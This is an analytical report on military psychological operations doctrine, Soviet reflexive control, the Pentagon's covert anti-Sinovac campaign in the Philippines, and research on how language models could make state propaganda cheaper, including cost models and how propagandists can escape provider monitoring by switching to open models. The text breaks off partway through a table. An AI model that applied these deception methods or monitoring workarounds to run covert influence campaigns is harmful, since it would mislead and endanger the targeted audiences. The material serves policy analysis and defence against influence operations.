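# Military psychological operations doctrine and AI-enabled state influence campaigns

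## How do the US military and its allies define and plan psychological operations?

Psychological operations (PSYOP) are planned military operations that convey selected information to foreign audiences in order to influence their behaviour. The familiar example is a leaflet urging soldiers to surrender, but PSYOP can also use radio programmes, posters, text messages and social media posts. The United States and its NATO allies have written doctrine for this work, which is official guidance that staffs follow unless a commander judges that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. Soviet theorists developed a related approach, called reflexive control, for steering an opponent's decisions. Since 2023 states have also used generative AI in covert campaigns, and analysts have tried to work out how much difference it makes. Doctrine helps with this question because it divides a campaign into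 separate jobs, including writing the message, which is not obviously the hardest of them.

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience. Some PSYOP falls outside this definition, such as a leaflet with the US Army's name on it. The definition also covers operations that are not military PSYOP, such as an intelligence service's network of fake accounts. A generative language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces new text in response to a written request.

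Propaganda is harder to define. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, uses the word for spreading any idea or narrative, misleading or true, to influence people, so even a government's press releases can qualify. The Pentagon once used it in a similarly neutral way, but Aftergood (2010), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, noted that new doctrine that January had adopted a negative definition. In 2014 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior officers who issue doctrine for all the US services, deleted their definition.

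### The definition and its limits

The detailed American text is the 2014 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.2* (JP 3-13.2). It describes planned operations that convey "selected information and indicators" to foreign audiences to influence the "emotions, motives, objective reasoning, and ultimately the behavior" of foreign governments, organisations, groups and individuals in the originator's favour. A target audience is any individual or group that planners select for influence, which can be a friendly village or a neutral government as well as an enemy unit.

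The first of three limits on this definition is that the audience must be foreign. When psychological operations soldiers spread safety information after a natural disaster inside the United States, the work is called civil authority information support, and the civilian agency in charge supplies the themes and approves every product.

To count as PSYOP, an activity must also have influence as its primary purpose. Otherwise, almost everything an army does would qualify. An air strike may terrify people who hear it, and planners must take that into account, but it is PSYOP only if its main purpose was to change what an audience believes and does.

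Every operation falls under a programme that the Secretary of Defense or the under secretary for policy has approved. The programme document sets out the objectives, the audiences, the themes to stress and to avoid, the media, the funding, who may approve individual products, and whether the United States will acknowledge them. A commander also needs a separate execute order before starting an operation.

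### Two changes of name

The official name for psychological operations has changed twice in fifteen years, but the definition has hardly changed. The doctrine of January 2010 used the term PSYOP, and the definition that Aftergood quoted from it matches the 2014 wording almost exactly. On 3 December 2010, a memo from the Secretary of Defense replaced the term with military information support operations (MISO). The updated edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Information Support Operations* (2010) used the new term throughout the existing text, on the grounds that it described the work more accurately. The Congressional Research Service mentions reports of administrative confusion afterwards, and some services went back to the old term.

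Secretary Pete Hegseth restored the term "psychological operations" (PSYOP) across the department on 2 December 2025. The Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025), issued under the Defense Department's new name, explains that the 2010 change was partly meant to escape "misleading or negative connotations". Hegseth reversed it because, he said, PSYOP fits the function better, removes confusion and helps to "revive the warrior ethos". The memo's definition is nearly the same as the earlier one, except that it refers to the department's objectives instead of the originator's. The deadline for carrying out the change was 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year.

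DefenseScoop's *Hegseth issues directive to bring back 'psyop' terminology* described the order as one of many Pentagon rebrandings. It also cited a more substantive complaint, which the name change does not address. Earlier in 2025, General Bryan Fenton, then head of US Special Operations Command, told lawmakers that the national security apparatus deserved an "F" for its information operations.

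It is not entirely clear which publication is in force. JP 3-13.2 belongs to a family headed by JP 3-13, the general publication on information operations. According to the Congressional Research Service primer, JP 3-04, *Information in Joint Operations* (2022), supersedes JP 3-13, and the term "information operations" is being removed from the military dictionary. However, the primer names no successor to JP 3-13.2, and Hegseth's memo orders the revision of a 2016 policy instruction without mentioning any joint publication. Most likely, JP 3-04 now supplies the general framework, while the 2014 text of JP 3-13.2 still supplies the detail on planning PSYOP, using some terms that the Pentagon has retired.

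Earlier editions of JP 3-13 treated PSYOP as one of five pillars of information operations, alongside computer network operations, electronic warfare, operations security and military deception. JP 3-04 starts from commanders' aims rather than these specialisms. "Operations in the information environment" combine several kinds of force to inform audiences, influence foreign actors, attack and exploit those actors' information and networks, and protect friendly ones. Influence is therefore one of several purposes, and PSYOP units are one means of pursuing it.

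### The seven phases

JP 3-13.2 sets out a seven-phase process and illustrates it with cases from the field. One is from Operation MARTILLO, a military and police effort by the United States, Guatemala and other countries to stop drugs, weapons and other contraband moving through Central America. In June and July 2012, a team of four soldiers and one civilian analyst, with help from three Marines, planned and developed five radio messages for Guatemala.

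The process begins with planning. A regional commander sends a proposed programme through the Joint Staff to the Secretary of Defense's office, where other departments give their views before the Secretary decides. The objectives follow a set form. A broad objective states a direction of change, such as "Decrease violence in Country X". Each supporting objective is a short sentence with the target audience (TA) as its subject and an observable action as its verb, as in "TA reports insurgent activity to local authorities". This form excludes objectives such as "raise awareness", which nobody could check. Planners also choose the first criteria of success at this stage, before anyone drafts a message.

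The next step is **target audience analysis**, in which analysts ask whether messages and actions can sway a given group, and whether that group could then bring about the objective. Much of the material comes from intelligence, and its quality varies enormously. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Psychological Operations* (2014) includes a British passage that grades such research in three tiers. The top tier includes, for example, a six-month project in which field teams in the country test hypotheses in the local language. A soldier asking the baker what might sway the neighbours is an example of tier two, and Internet research is tier three. In Guatemala, the target audience was the population in and around the coastal areas.

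In **series development**, the staff designs a series, which is everything that one audience will see and hear to achieve one supporting objective. If the objective is to get people to report crime through a hotline, the series might contain wanted posters, cards with the telephone number, radio broadcasts and personal appeals to community leaders. The Guatemalan effort was much simpler and relied on radio because nearly every household had a radio. The messages told listeners that the two governments were working together against traffickers, and indirectly answered a rumour that the US military had come to invade.

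In the **product development and design** phase, people write scripts, draw posters and record audio. They also pretest this material by checking whether members of the audience understand and accept the argument, which gives them a baseline for tests after delivery.

**Approval** comes next and is required before media production can start. The commander of the unit that made the series reviews it first, then it goes up through the staff sections to the officer with final authority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want that authority held at the lowest level the Secretary permits and call for a quick, simple process, presumably because messages about current events soon become less useful. The account of the Guatemalan case does not mention pretesting or approval.

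**Production, distribution and dissemination** turns the approved series into finished products, sends them to whoever will deliver them, and presents them to the audience. Messages can go out by loudspeaker, leaflet, television, text message, the Internet or conversation with respected local people. In Guatemala, several stations carried the messages, including Emisoras Unidas, one of the country's most popular.

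The last phase is **assessment**, though it also runs alongside all the others. It separates measures of performance, which record what the unit did (messages broadcast, leaflets dropped), from measures of effectiveness, which indicate whether the audience's behaviour changed. The Joint Chiefs warn that rival messages, spontaneous events and other factors outside anyone's control also shape behaviour. They advise planners to combine intelligence, opinion surveys, focus groups and other sources instead of relying on one. The US task force in Afghanistan had a detachment dedicated to assessment, with social scientists, media analysts and cultural advisers who tracked public opinion over time against a baseline.

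By that standard, the Guatemalan claim of success is weak. The case study reports positive effects "within weeks": smugglers changed their routes, propaganda against the United States declined, and patrols seized fast boats, cash and several tons of cocaine. But the broadcasts accompanied a multinational operation to intercept smugglers, and the patrols are enough to explain the new routes and the seizures. The case study also credits the messages with changing the smugglers' behaviour, although the audience was coastal residents. Residents who knew about the operation may have made the coast less comfortable for traffickers, but the case study contains no count of tips or calls, no survey, no baseline and no comparison with a stretch of coast that did not hear the broadcasts.

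The evidence in the same publication's other cases ranges from somewhat better to worse. In Peru, a US team advertised rewards for information about terrorist crimes, and several informants said when they collected their money that print and radio messages had prompted them to call. This connects the messages to an act by the intended audience, but it relies on the word of paid informants. In Afghanistan, the Joint Chiefs credit radio messages with influencing insurgents to stop fighting, after local police reported that six Taliban had surrendered. But the same passage describes the messages those men heard as being of "unknown origin". A well-staffed military organisation has this much trouble showing an effect even in its own best examples, so claims about the effects of anyone's propaganda deserve the same scrutiny.

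### Whose name is on the message

During planning, staff also decide whether and when the United States will acknowledge that it is the source of a message. Attribution can be immediate or delayed until operations allow it, and a message can be non-attributed if the programme expressly permits that.

Under Title 50 of the US Code, an activity meant to influence conditions abroad while keeping the US government's role hidden is a covert action and requires a presidential finding. Traditional military activities are exempt, a term that can be interpreted broadly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell planners to consider the law when they choose delayed attribution or no attribution. They add that the Chairman's standing instruction on military information support operations (MISO) "does not authorize covert MISO".

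An older scheme classifies material as white, grey or black. White products acknowledge their sponsor, grey ones do not specifically reveal a source, and black ones appear to come from somebody other than their true author. The American scheme does not match this one exactly, because it concerns whether the government acknowledges the material, while the older one concerns what the audience sees. A non-attributed post is grey if it carries no name and black if it carries the name of an invented local citizen. The difference is large for the people reading the post, and for the government if somebody exposes it.

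The colours come from text that the United Kingdom added to NATO's doctrine for British forces. According to that text, British PSYOP is mostly but not exclusively white, and black campaigns have generally succeeded less often than white ones.

### How NATO's version differs

NATO defines psychological operations as planned activities that use communication and other methods to influence the perceptions, attitudes and behaviour of "approved audiences", and so to affect political and military objectives. The American definition uses "foreign" instead of "approved". The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, gives this approval for information activities. NATO may rely on a political decision rather than a geographical limit because different places are foreign to different members. Its definition also explicitly includes political objectives, and it gives perceptions and attitudes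 the same weight as behaviour, whereas the American definition treats behaviour as the final aim.

NATO is stricter about truth than the American publication. Its staffs must base PSYOP on true information, because falsehood damages credibility in the long run, and products are "generally" attributable to NATO or to a partner that has agreed. The American publication includes a role for PSYOP in military deception, which deliberately misleads enemy decision-makers, and says commanders should weigh the gain against the lost credibility. NATO also tells staff to collect baseline data on an audience's normal attitudes and behaviour before they intervene, which the Guatemalan account lacks.

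The 2014 edition, AJP-3.10.1, may be out of date. The British government's page for it, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Psychological Operations (AJP-3.10.1)* (2015), marks it as withdrawn because it is no longer current. NATO has kept the function, though, since its *AJP 10 Strategic Communications* (2023) lists a military policy on psychological operations among its references.

### The Philippines campaign

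In June 2024, Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) revealed how far practice can depart from this doctrine. It drew on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, contractors, analysts and researchers. Reuters found that from the spring of 2020 until mid-2021, the US military used fake accounts posing as Filipinos to disparage Chinese masks, test kits and above all Sinovac, the first Covid-19 vaccine available in the Philippines. Reporters identified at least 300 such accounts on X, most of them created in the summer of 2020 and centred on a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". Soldiers and contractors ran the campaign from the military's psychological operations centre in Tampa, Florida. A parallel effort in Central Asia and the Middle East played on fears that the vaccine contained pork gelatin, which Sinovac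 denied.

The campaign meets the first two limits in the definition. Its audience was foreign, with Reuters finding no evidence that the military had targeted Americans, and its purpose was clearly influence. It was also authorised, but through decisions that removed one of the checks on which the 2014 doctrine relied. JP 3-13.2 allows an ambassador to restrict these operations within a country in peacetime, and at least six senior State Department officials objected to this one. But a secret order that Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed in 2019 had raised competition with China and Russia to the priority of active combat, which let commanders bypass the diplomats. Congress had also explicitly authorised clandestine military influence operations outside areas of active hostilities.

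In the older vocabulary the accounts were black, because they presented an American message as the opinion of ordinary Filipinos. The objective also fits the doctrine poorly. A senior officer involved told Reuters that the question was "how we could drag China through the mud". That aim is hard to restate in the required form, with the target audience (TA) as subject and an observable act as verb. The closest version is probably "TA refuses vaccination", and it is hard to imagine anyone approving that. The same officer said that the planners had not looked at the matter from a public health perspective, which suggests that any audience analysis left out the consequence most likely to hurt the audience.

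The campaign's effect is unknown. The accounts together had tens of thousands of followers, but Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether they put anyone off a vaccine. Vaccination in the Philippines was slow. By June 2021 only 2.1 million of 114 million people were fully vaccinated, and President Duterte was threatening to jail those who refused. But a controversy over a dengue vaccine had made many Filipinos distrustful years earlier, and suspicion of China was widespread for other reasons. As with the Guatemalan radio messages, the outcome may have had other causes. It would be inconsistent to demand proof that those messages helped but assume that this campaign did harm, and the case against running it does not depend on its having worked.

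Facebook staff told the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 that they had easily identified the campaign's accounts. The White House ordered an end to anti-vaccine messaging in spring 2021, but some posts continued through April and other deceptive Covid messaging lasted into the summer. A later Pentagon review faulted the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for concealing the campaign carelessly, and military leaders for exercising too little control over their contractors.

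The Pentagon's responses do not fit together well. Before publication, a senior official acknowledged secret propaganda against China's vaccine, while a spokeswoman pointed to Chinese disinformation blaming the United States for the virus. Reuters' *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) describes a document sent to the Philippine government on 25 June 2024, in which the department admitted sending Filipinos messages "questioning the safety and efficacy of Sinovac", called the effort "misaligned with our priorities", and said that Covid messaging about vaccines and origins had stopped in August 2021. Pete Nguyen, a Pentagon spokesman, would not confirm the document. He acknowledged that the Pentagon had distributed content about Sinovac, but said an initial review had found that the US military was not responsible for the posts Reuters cited.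 He declined to say whether contractors were responsible.

According to the senior official, the Pentagon has since rescinded the parts of Esper's order that let commanders bypass ambassadors, and has restricted operations aimed at "broad population messaging". The clandestine work continues, and in February 2024 General Dynamics IT won a $493 million contract to keep providing influence services to the military.

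## How did Soviet theory propose to steer an opponent's decisions?

In the Soviet theory of reflexive control, the sender passes the opponent prepared information, and the opponent then freely makes the decision the sender wanted. Thomas (2004), in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, describes the theory as close in meaning to "perception management", an American term for conveying or denying information to shape how foreign audiences and leaders see a situation. Thomas describes reflexive control as more ambitious, however, because Soviet theorists hoped to control an opponent and not merely manage one.

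The theory overlaps with two other Soviet practices, maskirovka and active measures, which Anderson (2018) treats separately in *The Sources of Russian Information Warfare*. Maskirovka means masking or camouflage, but the Soviet armed forces used the word for all kinds of concealment and military deception, including hiding equipment, building dummy weapons, making feints and spreading disinformation. Most armies do some of this, but Anderson writes that the Soviet army did it more widely than NATO and that regulations required its officers to use some form of maskirovka in an attack.

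Active measures were covert efforts to influence politics abroad, run mostly by the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service. KGB officers recruited agents of influence, placed unattributed articles in foreign newspapers and forged US government documents. After the Russian Orthodox Church joined the World Council of Churches in 1961, for example, the KGB helped choose the church's delegates, who denied reports that the Soviet state was persecuting believers.

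Reflexive control is a theory about leading an opponent to a particular decision, and either practice can serve it. A plywood decoy tank is maskirovka however the enemy responds. It is also reflexive control if the sender has worked out how the enemy commander will react to it and wants that reaction.

### Lefebvre's model of the opponent

Vladimir Lefebvre proposed the theory of reflexive control in 1963, while working on decision algorithms for the Soviet Ministry of Defence. *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective* (Chotikul, 1986) describes his disagreement with colleagues who used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They held that a commander should seek the best result that can be guaranteed however the enemy acts, and so should not rely on a guess about the enemy's decision. Lefebvre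 wanted a system that simulated the enemy's decisions alongside one's own. The enemy decides based on information about the battlefield and the forces on it, so a side that can alter this information may be able to alter the decision.

Lefebvre broke a decision down into the decision-maker's picture of the situation, goal and doctrine. Doctrine here means the decision-maker's usual way of getting from a situation and a goal to an action. Suppose army Y wants to cross a river, and its commander always attacks the more weakly defended of two bridges. Army X would rather fight at the north bridge. X's staff first work out what Y's commander believes about the bridges, including any mistaken beliefs, and what his goal and habits are. They use this to predict the attack he would make if left alone. Then they look for a change in his picture of the situation that would lead the same reasoning to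 the north bridge. They let Y's scouts see troops digging in at the south bridge, while hiding that they want the troops to be seen. Y's commander weighs the reports and attacks the north bridge.

The troops at the south bridge can be real or dummies, since the method works through the conclusion Y draws. X could also try to change Y's goal, for instance by threatening a supply depot so that defending it becomes more urgent than crossing the river. Chotikul also describes a destructive version, which aims to paralyse the opponent's decision-making instead of directing it.

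Lefebvre devised a notation for how two opponents, X and Y, picture a situation and each other's view of it. With T for the situation, Ty is the situation as Y sees it, and Tyx is X's picture of what Y sees. The expression Tyx → Ty stands for planting false information, so that the picture X has composed for Y becomes the picture Y holds. Similar expressions stand for planting a goal, a doctrine or a ready-made decision. Longer strings add further layers, so Txy is Y's picture of what X sees, and Txyx is X's picture of that. A basketball feint works at this deeper level, because it changes the defender's idea of what the attacker means to do. The notation does not help X with the hard part, which is finding out what Y actually believes.

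To do that, X has to study the opponent's "filter", a term used by Colonel S. Leonenko, one of the Russian theorists whom Thomas cites. The filter is the set of concepts, knowledge and experience that a commander uses to separate true reports from false ones and useful reports from useless ones. X's main task is to find its weak link. Leonenko also counted degrees of reflection. A side that ignores its opponent's thinking has degree zero. A side that models its opponent but assumes that the opponent is not modelling it has degree one. A side that allows for an opponent of degree one has degree two, and so on. The side with the higher degree should have the advantage. Lefebvre told Chotikul that American society as a whole stood at zero and Soviet society at one, but Chotikul gives no measurements for this comparison.

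### Fake missiles and other techniques

Thomas's main Cold War example is the display of fake intercontinental missiles at Soviet parades. Soviet planners knew that foreign military attachés regularly attended, because a parade was one of their few chances to gather military information legally. They also knew that the attachés would report in detail to their intelligence services, and that Western arms manufacturers studied the parades closely. So they built fake missiles with huge noses, to suggest that each carried several warheads, and prepared supporting evidence for Western intelligence officers to find when they checked. The West would overestimate Soviet missiles, and its scientists would waste time and money trying to copy technology that did not exist.

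In Lefebvre's terms, the planners left Western goals and habits alone and changed only the picture of the situation. Thomas names no Western laboratory that was misled, so the example illustrates the theory but doesn't test it. The method also requires predicting how the opponent will respond. A government that believes in enormous Soviet missiles may waste money copying them, but it may also become more cautious or build more missiles of its own. According to Anderson, Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about mass-producing missiles fed American fears of a "missile gap", which helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency in 1960. If so, the boasts had a large effect, but it was not clearly the one Khrushchev wanted, since Kennedy had campaigned on closing the gap.

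Thomas also reproduces a list of techniques from Colonel S. A. Komov, a prolific Russian writer on information warfare in the 1990s. The list is rather untidy, with "overload" appearing twice, but the techniques fall roughly into four groups.

| What the sender wants | Komov's techniques |
|---|---|
| The opponent hesitates or holds back | Distraction and paralysis (a threat to something vital); deterrence (an appearance of insurmountable superiority) |
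| The opponent wastes or misplaces forces | Exhaustion (useless operations); deception (moving forces to a threatened region); provocation (an action that helps the sender) |
| The opponent misses what is coming | Pacification (passing off preparations for an attack as training); overload (too many messages, or conflicting ones) |
| The opponent's political support weakens | Division (acting against the interests of a coalition); suggestion (legal, moral or ideological arguments); pressure (discrediting a government among its own people) |

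The means of steering an opponent included actions as well as messages. Major General M. D. Ionov, who began writing on the subject in the 1970s, listed ultimatums, weapons tests and limited strikes, along with deliberate cruelty towards civilians or prisoners as a form of pressure.

### How the KGB spread the AIDS story

Active measures often aimed at a much wider public, as with the story that the United States had created AIDS. On 17 July 1983 the Indian newspaper *Patriot*, a known outlet for KGB disinformation, printed a front-page letter under the headline "AIDS May Invade India: Mystery Disease Caused by U.S. Experiments". According to the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*, the letter was anonymous but supposedly written by a well-known American scientist.

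The earliest conclusive evidence of the campaign is a KGB document from September 1985, which Christopher Nehring obtained from the Bulgarian State Security archive. The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign* adds that researchers have never had access to the KGB's own foreign intelligence archive. The KGB's role in the original letter is therefore strongly inferred, not documented. A passage quoted in East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023) shows that the KGB later wanted to "create a favorable opinion for us abroad" by persuading people that AIDS had come from secret American experiments with biological weapons. The KGB also cited "facts" in the Indian press, meaning the *Patriot* letter.

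On 30 October 1985 the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* repeated the charge in an article called "Panic in the West". By citing *Patriot*, it could present the story as something foreigners had reported first. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, helped under the codename "Denver". The two services used forged documents and supposed experts to trace the virus to US military scientists at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

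*Soviets Sponsor Spread of AIDS Disinformation* (Bailey, 1987) reports that the story had appeared in major newspapers in more than 50 countries by April 1987. Kathleen Bailey was a State Department intelligence official with an obvious interest in exposing the campaign, and the figure does not show how many readers believed the story. The KGB's stated goal was a general change of opinion. The campaign did not depend on any particular minister or general making a particular decision, so it falls short of reflexive control in Lefebvre's sense.

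### How American doctrine differs

The seven phases of US doctrine also aim to change behaviour, but usually that of a group, such as villagers who might report insurgents. Reflexive control, at least in its military form, concentrates on the decision-maker, whether a commander, a staff or a government. Its closer American counterparts are military deception and information operations. In the 2014 definition that Anderson quotes, information operations aim to "influence, disrupt, corrupt, or usurp" an adversary's decision-making. That definition covers only activity during military operations, whereas Anderson finds no line between war and peace in Russian information warfare.

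The Soviet definition covers partners as well as opponents. Chotikul argues that Soviet leaders used the method on their own people, for example by describing the country as encircled by hostile capitalist states so that restrictions on liberty seemed reasonable. American doctrine, by contrast, limits psychological operations to foreign audiences.

The result of an operation looks easier to observe in the Soviet theory, because a single opponent either takes the intended decision or does not. American planners have to choose a measure of effectiveness and then gather evidence that an audience's behaviour has changed. Even when the opponent takes the intended decision, the operation may not have caused it, since a commander who attacks the north bridge may have preferred that option all along.

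### Does it work?

The best evidence in Thomas's article is a story from October 1993, when opponents of President Boris Yeltsin were occupying the Russian parliament building. During a large demonstration in their support, police let the crowd overrun a communications post, presumably so that the protesters would have a radio. The authorities then broadcast a staged conversation in which two senior officers discussed storming the building and one repeatedly ordered the other to "get the Chechen", meaning the speaker of parliament, Ruslan Khasbulatov. Within minutes, Khasbulatov and the other main leader, Alexander Rutskoi, came out onto the balcony and told the crowd to capture the Ostankino television station, which gave Yeltsin grounds to act against them.

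Here a specific decision did follow a specific message, but Thomas heard the story from a lieutenant in the Interior Ministry, which took part in the operation. The rebels, who had a large crowd outside, may also have had other reasons to want a television station. Chotikul concedes that nobody can scientifically validate the study's hypotheses about the theory's place in Soviet history. Some of the supporting evidence is weak, including Soviet success at chess and the popularity of guessing games among Soviet children.

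Secrecy might explain the lack of better evidence. According to Lefebvre, the Soviet authorities classified the subject soon after a KGB officer wrote a secret report on it in 1968. The classification shows that officials valued the theory, but it isn't evidence that the theory worked.

People also use the term "reflexive control" loosely. Thomas reports that some Russians consider the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme, a classic case of American reflexive control, because it drew the Soviet Union into ruinous spending. Yet Lefebvre had ranked the Americans at degree zero, meaning that they took no account of how an opponent sees things. Either his ranking was wrong or people had come to call any bad outcome for the losing side "reflexive control".

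The method can also fail because the sender has misread the opponent. If Y's commander expects a trick and attacks the bridge with more troops, X's display has sent the attack to the wrong place. Ionov warned that an enemy might detect the attempt and respond in kind, and that better reconnaissance made exposure more likely. Leonenko thought that computers would help opponents see through a deception, though a machine without human intuition might sometimes be easier to fool. Chotikul reports the Soviet view that the quality of the opponent's reasoning does not matter as long as the sender imitates it accurately. That may be true, but it hardly answers the objection, because the sender may not be able to imitate it accurately.

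Chotikul and Anderson disagree about whether the sender needs feedback. Chotikul writes that Soviet experiments showed reflexive control working without it, but gives no data from them. Anderson, drawing on the deception researchers Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig, considers feedback vital. Targets piece clues together in their own way, and other sources of information tend to expose a lie over time, so the deceiver has to keep adjusting. Anderson's position seems more plausible for any campaign that lasts longer than a single battle.

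A more modest defence is that the method works by encouraging people to do what they already want. The Institute for the Study of War's *Putin's Information Warfare In Ukraine* argues this about Russian operations from 2014. Russia sent soldiers without insignia, denied involvement and made nuclear threats, which helped persuade Western leaders to stay on the sidelines, as most of them wanted to do anyway. The institute judges that the same techniques would have failed against leaders determined to stop Russia, and it calls the results mixed. A sender who relies on existing wishes needs only a rough model of the opponent, but the effect of the information is then harder to judge, since the same leaders might have stayed out without it.

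### Reflexive control and generative AI

The present standing of reflexive control in Russia is uncertain. Wilde and Sherman (2023), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, question whether any unified theory of Russian information warfare exists, and suggest that its core, if it has one, is regime security. In an article on AI and irregular warfare, the Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, nonetheless describes reflexive control as a doctrine that Russia uses.

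Jacob and Angelov (2025) go further in *AI-Enhanced Reflexive Control*, arguing that AI has turned a manual craft into automated manipulation of whole populations, adjusted in real time. Their case study is the activity in Bulgaria of the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 websites that collect and amplify Russian disinformation. According to American University in Bulgaria's summary of the findings, *Reflexive Control in the Age of AI* (2025), Bulgaria received 12.4 times the Western European average volume of disinformation between December 2024 and April 2025. The analysts examined more than 643,000 pieces of content and found over 70% of them cross-posted between platforms. The 643,000 figure covers 45 countries, not Bulgaria alone, according to *The Data Behind the Russian “Pravda” Disinformation Network* by Sensika, which co-produced the research.

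These numbers measure how much the network published and don't identify any decision it changed. The meaning of the term has also shifted. Lefebvre's sender wanted to influence a particular decision by a particular opponent, while the Bulgarian study describes a campaign to spread doubt through a population. Sensika adds that much of the content comes from bots and aggregators. They copy material automatically, which is very different from using generative AI to model how someone reasons.

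*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) mentions reflexive control as one aim of "cognitive warfare", and argues that language models and AI agents allow such warfare on a massive scale at very little cost. The paper uses this claim to justify counting some of these systems as autonomous weapons, but does not test it. Cheap text would mainly help a sender deliver prepared information. To show that AI had improved reflexive control itself, researchers would need a system that models particular decision-makers, and would have to compare their decisions with and without its messages.

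## What did researchers expect language models to change, and does AI-written propaganda persuade?

In January 2023, researchers from Georgetown University, the Stanford Internet Observatory and OpenAI published *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), a detailed forecast of how language models might change covert campaigns. They drew on a two-day workshop in October 2021 with 30 experts on AI, influence operations and policy, though they do not present the result as the group's consensus. Most of their predictions are about what models "may" or "could" do, which makes them hard to prove wrong. However, they judged with high confidence that propagandists would find language models useful.

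One of the researchers' open questions was when easy-to-use text generators would reach the public. OpenAI largely answered it by releasing ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, before the researchers published.

### The predictions

The forecast uses the ABC framework, which the disinformation researcher Camille François set out in 2019. The framework describes an influence operation by its actors (who is behind it), its behaviour (techniques such as fake accounts or paid clicks) and its content (the stories and images it spreads). An operation can be deceptive in one of these respects and honest in another, as when automated accounts amplify a true story.

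The researchers expected falling costs to attract more propagandists and more kinds of them. There were already small-scale examples. One researcher adapted a freely available model to imitate users of the message board 4chan and posted more than 30,000 of its messages there. A medical student submitted machine-written comments to a public consultation in Idaho, and volunteers could not tell them from comments written by people. The researchers also expected firms that sell influence campaigns to become more important. Many of these firms look like ordinary marketing agencies, so AI companies would probably give them access.

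Researchers expected automation to make campaigns larger and lower the cost of existing tactics, such as testing a message on one platform before spreading it on others. It might also allow new tactics, such as chatbots that argue with targets one to one, or websites that show each reader an article written for their age, region and politics.

Researchers expected language models to make propaganda better written and harder to detect. Investigators have often found operations because many accounts posted identical text, or because a supposed local misused an idiom. A language model can produce thousands of differently worded posts in fluent prose. It can also write articles for a false front, which is an outlet, institute or journalist that looks independent but is controlled by the operation. Russian military intelligence ran one such outlet, the Inside Syria Media Center, and began to copy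 text between articles credited to different invented journalists, which a language model would have made unnecessary. An editor who had received one of the articles noticed the copying and started asking questions.

The analysis firm Graphika later checked these predictions against real campaigns. Apart from those about chatbots, the predictions mostly concern producing text, which American doctrine treats as part of one phase out of seven.

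### When a model is cheaper than a writer

The prediction about cost rests on a short calculation. Suppose a campaign needs *n* posts and pays its staff *w* an hour, and that each person writes *L_h* posts an hour. The work takes *n*/*L_h* hours, so writing by hand costs

*n* · *w* / *L_h*

With a model, the staff review drafts instead of writing posts. If only a share *p* of the drafts is usable, the campaign needs *n*/*p* drafts to end up with *n* posts. Each draft costs *c* to generate. It also costs *w*/*L_r* to review, where *L_r* is the number of drafts one person can review in an hour. The total is

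(*n*/*p*) · (*c* + *w*/*L_r*)

When *c* is close to zero, this becomes *n* · *w* / (*p* · *L_r*), which is less than the cost of writing by hand whenever

*L_r* / *L_h* > 1/*p*

The left side is the number of drafts a person can review in the time it takes to write one post. The right side is the average number of drafts needed to get one usable post. The wage cancels out, so the model can be cheaper even where propagandists earn very little, although *c* is no longer negligible at very low wages.

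In a hypothetical campaign of 10,000 posts, staff earn $20 an hour and can either write 10 posts or review 100 AI-written drafts in that time. Writing the posts by hand takes 1,000 hours and costs $20,000. If a quarter of the drafts are usable, staff must review 40,000 of them, which takes 400 hours and costs $8,000. At that usable rate, reviewing saves money only if staff review drafts more than four times as fast as they write posts. Here they review 10 times as fast, but at 40 drafts an hour the saving would disappear.

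In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) put estimates from real operations into this calculation. Job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. Based on studies of programmers working with AI, Musser assumed that people review posts 2 to 10 times as fast as they write them. Because these figures are uncertain, Musser ran the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of them. On average, a model began to save money once 25% of its drafts were usable, with a plausible range of 12% to 51%. If 75% were usable, a campaign of 10 million tweets would save about $3 million, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

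For a government, $3 million is a small sum. The Pentagon's 2024 influence contract with General Dynamics IT was worth more than 160 times as much. The calculation also leaves out the fake accounts, and Musser points out that maintaining a large network of them often costs more than writing the posts. But it leaves out any improvement in quality too, which could matter more than the money to an operation whose staff write the target language badly.

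Musser then asked whether AI companies could remove the saving by monitoring their customers. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for propagandists and close their accounts, and each closure takes up some of the operation's staff time. If the only alternative is writing by hand, good enough monitoring can wipe out the whole advantage of using the model. But propagandists can also use an open model, which anyone can download and run unobserved. If the best open model performs 90% as well as the company's, monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million tweets, because beyond that point the propagandist will switch to the open model. Musser gives $740,000 for a similar comparison elsewhere in the paper, so the figure is rough, but both amounts are well below $3 million. CopyCop, a Russia-linked network of fake news sites, later turned to open models.

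States seem to gain little from building their own models. In Musser's example, a propagandist can spend $600 adapting an open model so that 85% of its output is usable, or $4.6 million training a new one whose output is always usable. Training the new model pays for itself only after about 410 million posts. According to one estimate, the Chinese government fabricates 448 million social media comments a year, but many separate officials write them, and no single office would recover the investment. This reasoning covers only the financial cost of propaganda, and a state might want its own model for secrecy or already have one for other purposes.

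### Where a campaign can be stopped

To use a language model successfully, a propagandist needs a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text and an audience that the text can influence. Goldstein and colleagues treat each of these as a stage where someone could intervene.

| Stage | Example of a measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model design and construction | Developers build models whose output is easier to detect | Propagandists can move to another developer's model |
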